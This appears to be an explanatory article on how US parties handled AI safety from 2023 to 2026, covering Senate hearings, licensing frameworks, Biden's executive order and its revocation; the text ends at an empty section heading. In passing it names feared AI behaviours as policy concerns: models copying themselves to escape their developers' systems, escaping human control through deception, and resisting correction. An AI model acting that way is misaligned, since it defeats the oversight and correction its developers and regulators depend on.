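# AI safety in US party politics: from the bipartisan proposals of 2023 to the split of 2024–25

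## May 2023 to May 2024: hearings, forums and two bipartisan blueprints

AI safety is the work and rules meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Its central concerns are catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Some American politicians also use the term to cover biased decisions or harmful speech. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 senators from both parties proposed requiring developers of these models to get a federal license. By early 2025 a Republican administration had revoked the main federal order on AI safety, and the leaders of the two parties had moved far apart on the issue.

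ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, brought AI safety to Congress's attention. It gave millions of people, including senators, their first direct experience of a large language model. At the time, Democrats and their independent allies held the Senate by 51 seats to 49, and Republicans held the House by a handful of seats, so no AI law could pass without votes from both parties.

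Most of what senators produced in this period was not legislation. A bill is legal text that a committee can amend and the chamber can vote on, while a framework is a few pages on what a future bill ought to contain. A framework binds nobody and leaves the hard definitions for later, so a senator risks much less by signing one than by voting for a bill.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI companies. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read in his voice.

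After the hearing, the law firm Pillsbury reported that several senators had backed a new federal agency for AI, including the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), confirms their support but also shows considerable doubt about the idea in both parties.

Altman gave his fullest proposal in answer to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who wanted specifics "in plain English". It had three parts:

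1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away.
2. A set of safety standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, which a model would have to pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's systems.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit compliance.

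Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the line should fall. Altman replied that the easiest measure was compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, though the threshold would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a line based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. Either way, he wanted small companies and open-source developers to be exempt from the strictest rules.

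Graham, of South Carolina, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a reactor without a license. He wanted AI to be licensed too, by an agency that could put a company out of business. Welch, of Vermont, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and "absolutely" had to have an agency. Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, also hoped for an agency but doubted that Congress had the speed or the expertise. He could not remember large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

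IBM's witness, Montgomery, disagreed with the other two. She wanted what she called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is greatest, rather than rules for the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency, she answered "I don't think so" and added that existing regulators could act in their own fields. She allowed that some tools might need a license. Later, under friendlier questioning from Booker, she accepted that one could imagine the need for a specialized agency, so she was less opposed to the idea than her exchange with Graham suggests.

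Senators from both parties had doubts. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that an agency would be helpless without money and scientific staff, and told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around them." Kennedy asked the panel to assume that Congress might act without understanding AI and damage it, and that a "berserk wing" of the field might kill everyone. When Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, Kennedy called it a good suggestion but said he was not sure he agreed.

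Hawley asked about models that predict and steer voters' opinions, and about systems that learn from personal data how to hold a person's attention. He also asked each witness about the open letter of March 2023, which had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Altman rejected a pause of fixed length. Two Democrats, Blumenthal and Booker, also dismissed the idea, with Blumenthal arguing that America's adversaries would not stop. Hawley was skeptical of creating an agency to regulate AI because, he argued, agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. He wanted Congress to give people access to the courts instead, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), leads with elections and company liability and omits licensing.

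Very little of the three-hour hearing concerned catastrophe. Blumenthal read Altman a line Altman had once written calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Near the end, both Marcus and Altman remarked that the session had dealt mostly with present-day risks. The senators agreed that Congress had failed on social media and should not fail again, but they had not agreed on which danger from AI they were trying to prevent.

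### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework

Four months later Hawley backed a licensing scheme after all, in the framework he and Blumenthal announced on 8 September 2023. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, reported that Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year.

The text, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, has five parts. The first would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The two senators included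 these rules expressly to limit industry capture, which Hawley had complained about in May.

The second part is recognizably Hawley's. The oversight body could take action against companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or "otherwise cause cognizable harms", and private individuals could sue them. State attorneys general might get enforcement powers too. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies.

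The remaining three parts propose more familiar measures. One calls for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. Another would make developers disclose to users their models' training data, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the models. The last would give people notice and a human review when AI makes a decision against them, and would set strict limits on generative AI for children.

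The framework left much undefined, including what makes a model "sophisticated" and how safe a model must be to get a license. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, welcomed the framework but pointed out that a licensing regime first needs definitions of safety and harm. Blumenthal was still confident, telling a hearing the following week, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

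### The Insight Forums

The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had meanwhile started a separate process, the Insight Forums, because he considered ordinary committee hearings too slow for AI. He held nine closed forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023 with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists who attended.

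The first forum drew 22 guests, among them Altman, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and more than 60 senators, who were not allowed to ask questions. About 60 percent of the guests came from prominent technology companies. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended and called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent". Schumer was delighted. He told reporters, in remarks that Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. That question was very easy to agree on, but the guests divided over the next one, whether Congress should create a new agency or use existing ones.

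Later guest lists were broader. The second forum, on innovation, included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had published a manifesto against AI regulation the week before, and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organized the pause letter. A reporter saw J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, going in. Other sessions covered workers, elections, privacy and liability, copyright, and national security. By the seventh, 127 people had attended, 13 of them from labor unions. Young said that month that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government but had found no very significant differences.

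The eighth forum, on 6 December, covered "doomsday scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer asked whether AI could make a deadly new pathogen easier to create or could surpass the smartest humans. He also raised the release of open models, which anyone can download, and asked whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down. He then gave the 17 participants thirty seconds each to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the odds they put on a catastrophic and a good outcome from AI that matches people at most mental work.

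Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI safe, put his p(doom) in double digits. He argued in a written statement that building such systems with anything like present technical understanding would end in loss of control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell refused to give a number because the outcome depends on what people decide. He told Miller that several participants answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in the matter. Hodan Omaar, of a technology think tank, likened the risk to other hypothetical and unproven dangers, such as physicists making a black hole in a particle accelerator. Okezue Bell, of the nonprofit Fidutam, wanted more attention to discrimination and disinformation, which he thought could grow into something much larger.

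Closing the session, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, named four points of agreement. AI brings both immediate and long-term risks. Competition among open-source developers could help safety if the leading companies opened up their models more. Government must create and enforce guardrails to prevent a race to the bottom. Research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, is key to reducing existential risk, and the federal government should support it. Schumer gave these conclusions minutes after the discussion ended, and given what Russell and Omaar reported, he overstated the agreement. Still, the Senate majority leader had endorsed federal support for research to reduce the risk of human extinction, at a session he co-hosted with two Republicans.

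Miller lists only two senators besides the four hosts who attended any part of the eighth forum, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, both Democrats. More than 60 senators had attended the first. Musk and Zuckerberg helped draw that crowd, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the fall to six suggests that few senators cared much about this particular risk.

### The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework

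On 16 April 2024 a second group of senators wrote to Schumer's group about extreme risks from AI: Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Their announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Reed), presents the plan as the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks. The plan covers biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and focuses throughout on the danger that foreign adversaries, terrorists or lesser criminals might misuse a powerful model.

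The full text, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers models that meet two conditions. They must be trained using more than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in President Biden's AI order of October 2023. They must also be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. The senators meant these conditions to cover only future models, and wanted the compute threshold reviewed regularly.

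Duties would attach at three stages:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sell or rent very large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases or usage and check who their customers are, foreign ones especially.
- **Development.** A developer would notify the overseer before training begins, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and protect the model from theft and leaks.
- **Deployment.** The developer would need a license before release. The overseer would examine one thing only, whether the safeguards against the four dangers suffice. Licenses would come in tiers: a low-risk model could go out as open source, a riskier one only to vetted customers or for limited public use.

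The senators left open who the overseer should be. They suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department (which has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets), a new agency, or a new interagency body modeled on the committee that screens foreign investments.

In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI welcomed the plan as one of the first in Congress to directly address extreme risks, but objected that the senators had dealt with misuse and left out loss of control. A highly capable autonomous system might behave in ways its makers cannot predict, and could do catastrophic damage even in the hands of people who mean well.

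The text supports this criticism. The license review would cover only the four dangers, so a model that gave no help to weapon-makers but tended to resist correction or copy itself onto other machines would pass, unless someone classed that behavior as a cyber threat. Altman had given self-copying as his example of a dangerous ability eleven months earlier. The senators did ask the overseer to study unforeseen risks and report them to Congress, so loss of control could be added later, but until then nothing in the plan would have held up a license on that ground.

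The two frameworks have a license in common and differ on almost everything else:

| | Hawley–Blumenthal (September 2023) | Romney–Reed–Moran–King (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4; models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Future models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or meant for four sensitive fields |
| Harms | Privacy, civil rights, deepfakes, elections, children, national security | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats |
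| What triggers a license | Developing a covered model | Releasing a covered model |
| Duties on computing suppliers | Export controls | Reporting and customer checks |
| Overseer | A new independent body | Four options, two of them existing departments |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Yes | None proposed |
| Open-source release | No specific rule | Allowed for low-risk models |

The first plan is broad and would have applied immediately to products already on sale. The second would not have affected existing products, and it avoids lawsuits and civil rights, on which the parties already disagreed. It is also much easier to turn into a statute, and Romney introduced a bill in December 2024. The two frameworks put three Republican senators, Hawley, Romney and Moran, on record in favor of licensing. Graham had also backed it in the hearing, which makes four of the 49 Republican senators. Licensing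 had bipartisan sponsors, but these documents don't show that it had broad support among Senate Republicans.

### The Senate roadmap

Schumer's group published its own conclusions on 15 May 2024, two days before the deadline Romney's group had set for public comments. The Senate AI Working Group's 31-page *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as the Senate roadmap, drew on the forums and on conversations with experts, who numbered more than 150 according to SiliconANGLE's *Bipartisan Senate group proposes $32B in annual federal funding for AI innovation* (2024).

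In its firmest recommendation, the four senators called for federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The figure came from a national security commission's 2021 final report, as FedScoop noted, and Schumer had already heard it from a guest at the first forum.

The senators were much more tentative about the most dangerous systems. They encouraged standard methods for testing models and supported a "capabilities-focused risk-based" approach, in which how a model is treated depends on what it can do and how much harm could follow, according to the group's summary in Architecture & Governance's *Senate Artificial Intelligence Working Group Releases Landmark Policy Roadmap*. They also asked for money for the AI Safety Institute, the new federal office for testing models, and for its parent agency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's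 *All-In on AI* (2024). Both requests bear on catastrophic risk, but neither would by itself oblige a company to do anything.

The roadmap left the rest to the committees. They were to work out whether and when developers should be held accountable for harm their models cause, a question Hawley had thought simple a year earlier. They were also to examine how existing regulations apply to AI, consider bans on uses such as social scoring, and write a federal privacy law. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the roadmap itself contained no specific legislation.

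Businesses liked it. Richards (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations and found many that the Chamber had long championed. According to Lawfare, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, also applauded it, which fits what his company's witness had told Graham. People who had hoped for rules were understandably disappointed, since a year of hearings and forums had produced a specific funding figure for innovation but no comparably specific duty for developers. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and its dangers, complained in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* that existential risks had received only a minor share of the forums' time.

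A defender could reply that the group had never intended to write a bill, and that Senate committees do that work. But this made timing important, because the committees had less than eight months before that Congress expired, with a presidential election in between. National Journal titled its article *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*.

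## October 2023 to December 2024: Biden's order, Republican opposition and the campaign

On 30 October 2023, while Schumer's forums were still under way, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main federal action on AI safety of his presidency. An executive order instructs agencies under existing laws, and a president can issue or revoke one without Congress. That made Biden's order an easy campaign target, since a candidate could promise to cancel it if elected.

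### Biden's order

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, but the part that mattered most to frontier developers takes up only about one. Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce wrote a technical definition, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody outside the companies knew of a model trained with that much computation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

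A company above the threshold had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need in order to run the model, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them.

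Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, which Altman had described to the Senate in May. Biden's definition of a dangerous model also included one that could escape human control through deception. His order covered loss of control, which Romney's group would leave out of its framework six months later, but only required companies to report on it. The government could not use this requirement to stop a release, however bad the test results, so it was much weaker than the licenses that senators were proposing.

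Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents authority over private industry for national defense. He relied on it because Congress had not passed a new law. Opponents could readily argue that the requirement used powers designed for military production on companies that might only be planning to build the models it covered.

The order instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, to produce guidelines for testing models. Almost immediately afterward, on 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that Commerce would set up an AI Safety Institute, which the department put inside NIST. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the institute's work as research on measuring safety, evaluations of models, and guidelines for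 reducing risk. Congress had not authorized the institute, so a later president could close it.

The order's civil rights provisions did not depend on the compute threshold. Biden said AI policy had to be consistent with his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". He asked the Justice Department for a report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing, and the Labor Department for guidance to federal contractors on discrimination in hiring. Other clauses dealt with public benefits, tenant screening and mortgage lending.

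Biden could have issued these provisions as a separate order, but his drafters mixed the subjects even where they did not need to. As a result, a Republican who disliked federal rules on bias could find them in the safety provisions too. The order's opening paragraph lists "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" before national security, and its definition of red-teaming includes the search for "discriminatory outputs".

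### Trump's pledge and the Scalise meeting

On 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed the order, Donald Trump, then the leading candidate for the Republican nomination, promised to cancel it. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, he said he would also "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He accused the secretary of homeland security, Alejandro Mayorkas, of using AI to censor political speech.

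The complaint about the order was odd because Biden had asked for ways to label AI-generated content but had not directed anyone to police political opinions. He had also named "the chilling of First Amendment rights" as a risk of misusing personal data. In the Examiner's account, Trump did not object to the reporting duty or the testing of dangerous models. Four days later, two Republican senators, Rounds and Young, co-hosted Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios.

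House Republicans made a broader case the following June, a month after the Senate roadmap came out. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, met the Republican committee chairs and the Republican members of the House's AI task force. A person in the room told Axios that those present opposed both Biden's order and the roadmap, and that House Republicans would not support bills that did any of the following:

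- set up agencies
- require licenses
- spend money on research and development
- "unleash" trial lawyers on developers
- favor one technology over another
- burden new developers

This list ruled out most of the Senate's main ideas, including the licensing in both bipartisan frameworks, the lawsuits Hawley wanted and the $32 billion a year in the roadmap. Republicans controlled the House, so their leaders could keep such bills off the floor whatever the Senate did.

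The full list comes from one unnamed source, but Scalise and others confirmed the main points publicly. Scalise told Fox News that there was "no consensus right now" and that new regulations would "solve a problem that doesn't exist". He asked why the United States would want to cede ground to China. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, said that Scalise had been clear about "universal licensing requirements" and new agencies. Obernolte still hoped to pass a short list of easy bills that year. His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, told Axios he was surprised at how unfamiliar Scalise was with the task force's work.

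Young told Axios that he and Scalise were "actually in agreement", with "no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime". This was consistent with the roadmap he had helped write, which proposed neither. He and Scalise differed mainly over money, and Young's spokesperson pointed out that the two AI bills most likely to pass authorized no new funds. Hawley was by now the exception, as he and Blumenthal still planned a bill that included licensing. They were discussing it with IBM, which opposed licensing.

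### The campaign in July 2024

The Republican platform, adopted in Milwaukee in July, turned Trump's pledge into party policy. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, Republicans promised to repeal the "dangerous" order, saying it held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI developers. They also promised AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. The platform kept Trump's grievance about speech and added the economic objection that House Republicans had made in June, but neither addressed whether the government should know about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

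Trump chose Vance as his running mate on 15 July. Vance had worked in venture capital, and as a senator he had been suspicious of the largest technology companies. Earlier that year he had written on X that AI undoubtedly carried risks, that left-wing bias was one of the biggest, and that open source was the solution. At a Senate Commerce hearing on 11 July, he worried that chief executives were warning about safety to get rules that would protect their own companies from competition. Vance concluded that Congress should be slow to regulate, whereas Hawley, who had made much the same complaint about captured regulators in 2023, had then designed an agency with conflict-of-interest rules.

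The day after Trump's choice, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced on their podcast that they would support him. They run Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm with investments in AI start-ups. They cited the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency companies, its proposal to tax gains on investments not yet sold, and its approach to AI. They argued that AI rules would favor big companies, which can afford to comply, over what they called "little tech". The reporting duty did not affect little tech, because training a model with 10^26 operations cost far more than most start-ups could raise. A license requirement or a much lower threshold would have been a more serious problem for them. In October, Horowitz told his staff that he would also give money to support Harris, a friend.

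Harris became the Democratic candidate after Biden withdrew on 21 July. She had been closely involved in his AI policy, and she used "AI safety" in its broad sense. In her London speech announcing the institute, she acknowledged the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, but argued that a faulty algorithm that costs an elderly patient his health coverage is also an existential threat to him. She rejected the idea that a government must choose between protecting the public and encouraging innovation. As a candidate she said much less about regulation. At the Democratic convention in August, she promised that the US would lead the world in AI and that America, not China, would win the competition for the century.

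### The Commerce Committee markup of 31 July 2024

Ten days after Biden's withdrawal, the Senate Commerce Committee met to amend and vote on a long list of bills. The most important for AI safety was the Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the committee, had written it with Young, and its other sponsors included the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. The institute would develop voluntary standards and test models with the national laboratories, but it would not issue licenses.

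The committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas, had prepared dozens of amendments. One would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order and similar documents, Axios reported. That amendment had no co-sponsors.

Cruz argued in *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, a Senate Commerce Committee opening statement published by his staff, that rich AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy, which protects them from smaller rivals. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and warned that China would happily let Congress handicap American companies. He also attributed the administration's actions on AI to the leadership of Harris, by then the Democratic candidate.

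Some evidence supported Cruz's suspicion. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had all endorsed the bill that week. But it is hard to see how voluntary standards would keep a competitor out of the market. Cruz's argument works better against licensing, which the committee was not considering. According to MeriTalk, his answer was that Biden had given NIST the job of guiding other agencies toward "standards by which to regulate AI", and that the bill would make this permanent.

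| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Cruz: repeal Biden's order | Rejected, reportedly 12–14 |
| Cruz: remove the AI Safety Institute from S. 4178 | Rejected |
| Cruz: no presidential AI rules unless Congress authorizes them | Rejected |
| Cruz: bar federal guidance on equity in AI | Adopted |
| S. 4178, as amended | Approved by voice vote |
| CREATE AI Act | Approved 19–7 |

When Cruz moved to repeal the order, he reminded his colleagues that the platform "just adopted in Milwaukee" called for it, according to FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI*. The reported 12–14 vote on his amendment is uncertain because it comes from a machine-written summary of the meeting, Citizen Portal's *Congress debates critical AI regulations amid rising tensions* (2024). The same site's *Senator Cruz battles Biden's AI regulation agenda* (2024) gives identical numbers for the previous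 amendment, on environmental assessments, so the software may have confused the two. The numbers are still plausible, since the committee had 14 members on the Democratic side and 13 Republicans, and the law firm DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) reported that Republican amendments failed mostly along party lines.

Cruz did win an amendment on bias. It would have required the president to prohibit federal agencies from advising that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", or that developers should assess "disparate impact" (harm that falls more heavily on one group, even if nobody intended it). MeriTalk reported that it also barred guidance that one race or sex is superior or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. The committee, which had a Democratic majority, thus treated safety and equity as separate issues, sending the Senate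 a bill that kept Biden's safety institute but contradicted his policy on equity.

The voice vote on S. 4178 is limited evidence of agreement, because members call out aye or no together and nobody records individual votes. Blackburn, Wicker and Young had sponsored the bill, but the vote doesn't show how many other Republicans wanted it.

The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) recorded a vote count on the CREATE AI Act, a bill from Heinrich and Young to give researchers access to computing power and data through a national facility. If all 14 members on the Democratic side voted for it, five Republicans joined them and seven opposed it. The bill placed no restrictions on developers, so Republican resistance that day went beyond safety rules.

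Some Republicans had gone further than Young. The committee also approved by voice vote a bill from John Thune of South Dakota and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require companies deploying "critical-impact" AI to carry out detailed risk assessments. Thune became the Senate's Republican leader the following January. Another bill, from the Republican Shelley Moore Capito and the Democrat John Hickenlooper, would have NIST write specifications for independent evaluators of AI systems, an idea similar to the audits Altman had proposed.

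### Two bipartisan proposals after the election

In Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024), Tony Samp, DLA Piper's head of AI policy, had called November and December the window for "eventual compromise on AI legislation". On 5 November Trump won the presidency and Republicans won both chambers of Congress. Republicans then had little reason to compromise on AI bills in December because they could write their own in January.

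Romney nevertheless introduced his bill on 19 December, with Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Its name was the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616. It would turn the framework of April into law and settle who the overseer should be: a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under an official with experience in national security. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Before release, a covered model would go through these steps:

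1. The developer runs an evaluation designed by the office, then sends in the results and notifies the office that it wants to release the model.
2. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days. It judges whether the developer has done enough to stop the model from adding to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, compared with what a person could do without the model.
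3. If the safeguards are insufficient, the office may prohibit the release. It must explain its decision.
4. The developer can ask for a new review or appeal to the secretary of commerce.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and companies that broke the rules faced fines of up to $1 million a day. The scheme was still milder than the April framework, which barred developers from releasing a model until the overseer had licensed it. Under the bill, a developer could release a model after testing it and giving notice, unless the office objected. The text does not expressly require the developer to wait during a review, though it lets the secretary set timelines.

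The sponsors also did not take up MIRI's criticism that they had ignored loss of control. Instead, S. 5616 would have barred the office from requiring tests for anything except the five listed risks. The office could only have studied other dangers and reported on them to Congress every two years. For the listed risks, the bill would have let the government block a model, a power it lacked under Biden's order, which was still in force and covered a wider set of dangers.

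The bill went to the Commerce Committee and died there two weeks later, when that Congress ended. Romney retired at the same time.

The House task force had finished its report two days before Romney introduced his bill. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had each appointed 12 members in February, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. The members ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on the left of the Democratic Party, to firm conservatives such as Eric Burlison of Missouri. Their report ran to 253 pages, with "66 key findings, and 89 recommendations, organized into 15 chapters" (quoted in Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*).

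The task force members reached agreement by avoiding licensing. The report favored small steps and sector-by-sector regulation through existing agencies, much as task force member French Hill had urged after the Scalise meeting. It found little evidence so far for restricting open models. It had chapters on subjects such as agriculture, health care and energy, but none on catastrophic risk. Both leaders welcomed the report. In the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), Johnson speaks of American leadership and the benefits of AI, while Jeffries adds that "appropriate guardrails" must stop bad actors.

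The report was not binding, and the task force ended with that Congress, but Obernolte remained influential. In May 2025, Brett Guthrie, a House committee chairman, attributed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws to Obernolte and other task force members, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025).

The Safety Institute bill got a little further than Romney's. Schumer and Rounds had co-sponsored it, and on 18 December it was placed on the Senate's calendar of bills ready for debate, according to FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The CREATE AI Act had joined the calendar a day earlier. The Senate did not vote on either bill before the session ended, so the institute still had no law protecting it at the start of 2025. Supporters introduced a bill of the same name in February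 2026, which again went to the Commerce Committee.

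## January 2025 to December 2026: revocation, Vance's speech and votes in Congress

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and gave no reason related to AI. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists Biden's order as the 59th of 78 items, between one on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening paragraph, Trump complains about diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism".

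### What ended and what survived

The duty to report on models above 10^26 operations ended with Biden's order. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule for these reports in 2024 but had not finished it. Agencies' other work under the order did not lapse automatically. Trump dealt with it three days later in a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct the new policy, for agencies to suspend, revise or rescind. He also called for revisions to two White House memos on federal agencies' own AI within 60 days, and an action plan within 180.

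The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump wanted AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", much as the Republican platform had promised. His order uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order.

Trump initially kept Biden's order of 14 January 2025 on building AI infrastructure, which stayed in force until 23 July, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The list of orders Trump revoked on 20 January included one that Biden had signed on 16 January, so Trump's staff probably left the infrastructure order alone on purpose.

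The AI Safety Institute also survived, although no law protected it. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its staff kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. By October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology had a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same office under a third name. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the center and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test advanced AI agents.

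### Vance in Paris

JD Vance, now vice president, spoke at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, adding that this had been the conference's title a couple of years earlier. He meant the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, the week Harris announced the institute. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

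Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four main points:

1. American AI technology should be the best in the world and the standard everywhere.
2. Governments should avoid excessive regulation.
3. AI should be free of ideological bias.
4. AI should develop in a way that benefits workers.

Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes Vance as saying that AI would "never replace human beings". He thought that industry leaders who spoke of replacing workers were missing the point, because AI would make people more productive and prosperous.

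Vance also repeated a charge he had made in the Senate seven months earlier. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, considered this obvious. The question is a fair one about Altman's 2023 request for licensing, though IBM, a far older incumbent, had opposed licensing.

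The speech was less hostile to safety than its opening line suggests. Vance said his approach "doesn't mean" that all concerns about safety "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). In *Emergency blog post*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage inferred that Vance would accept very light safety rules, if any. Brundage also hoped the speech was a sign that both parties would agree on keeping China and Russia from stealing American AI.

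The United States did not sign the summit's joint statement. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations did.

### The ban on state AI laws

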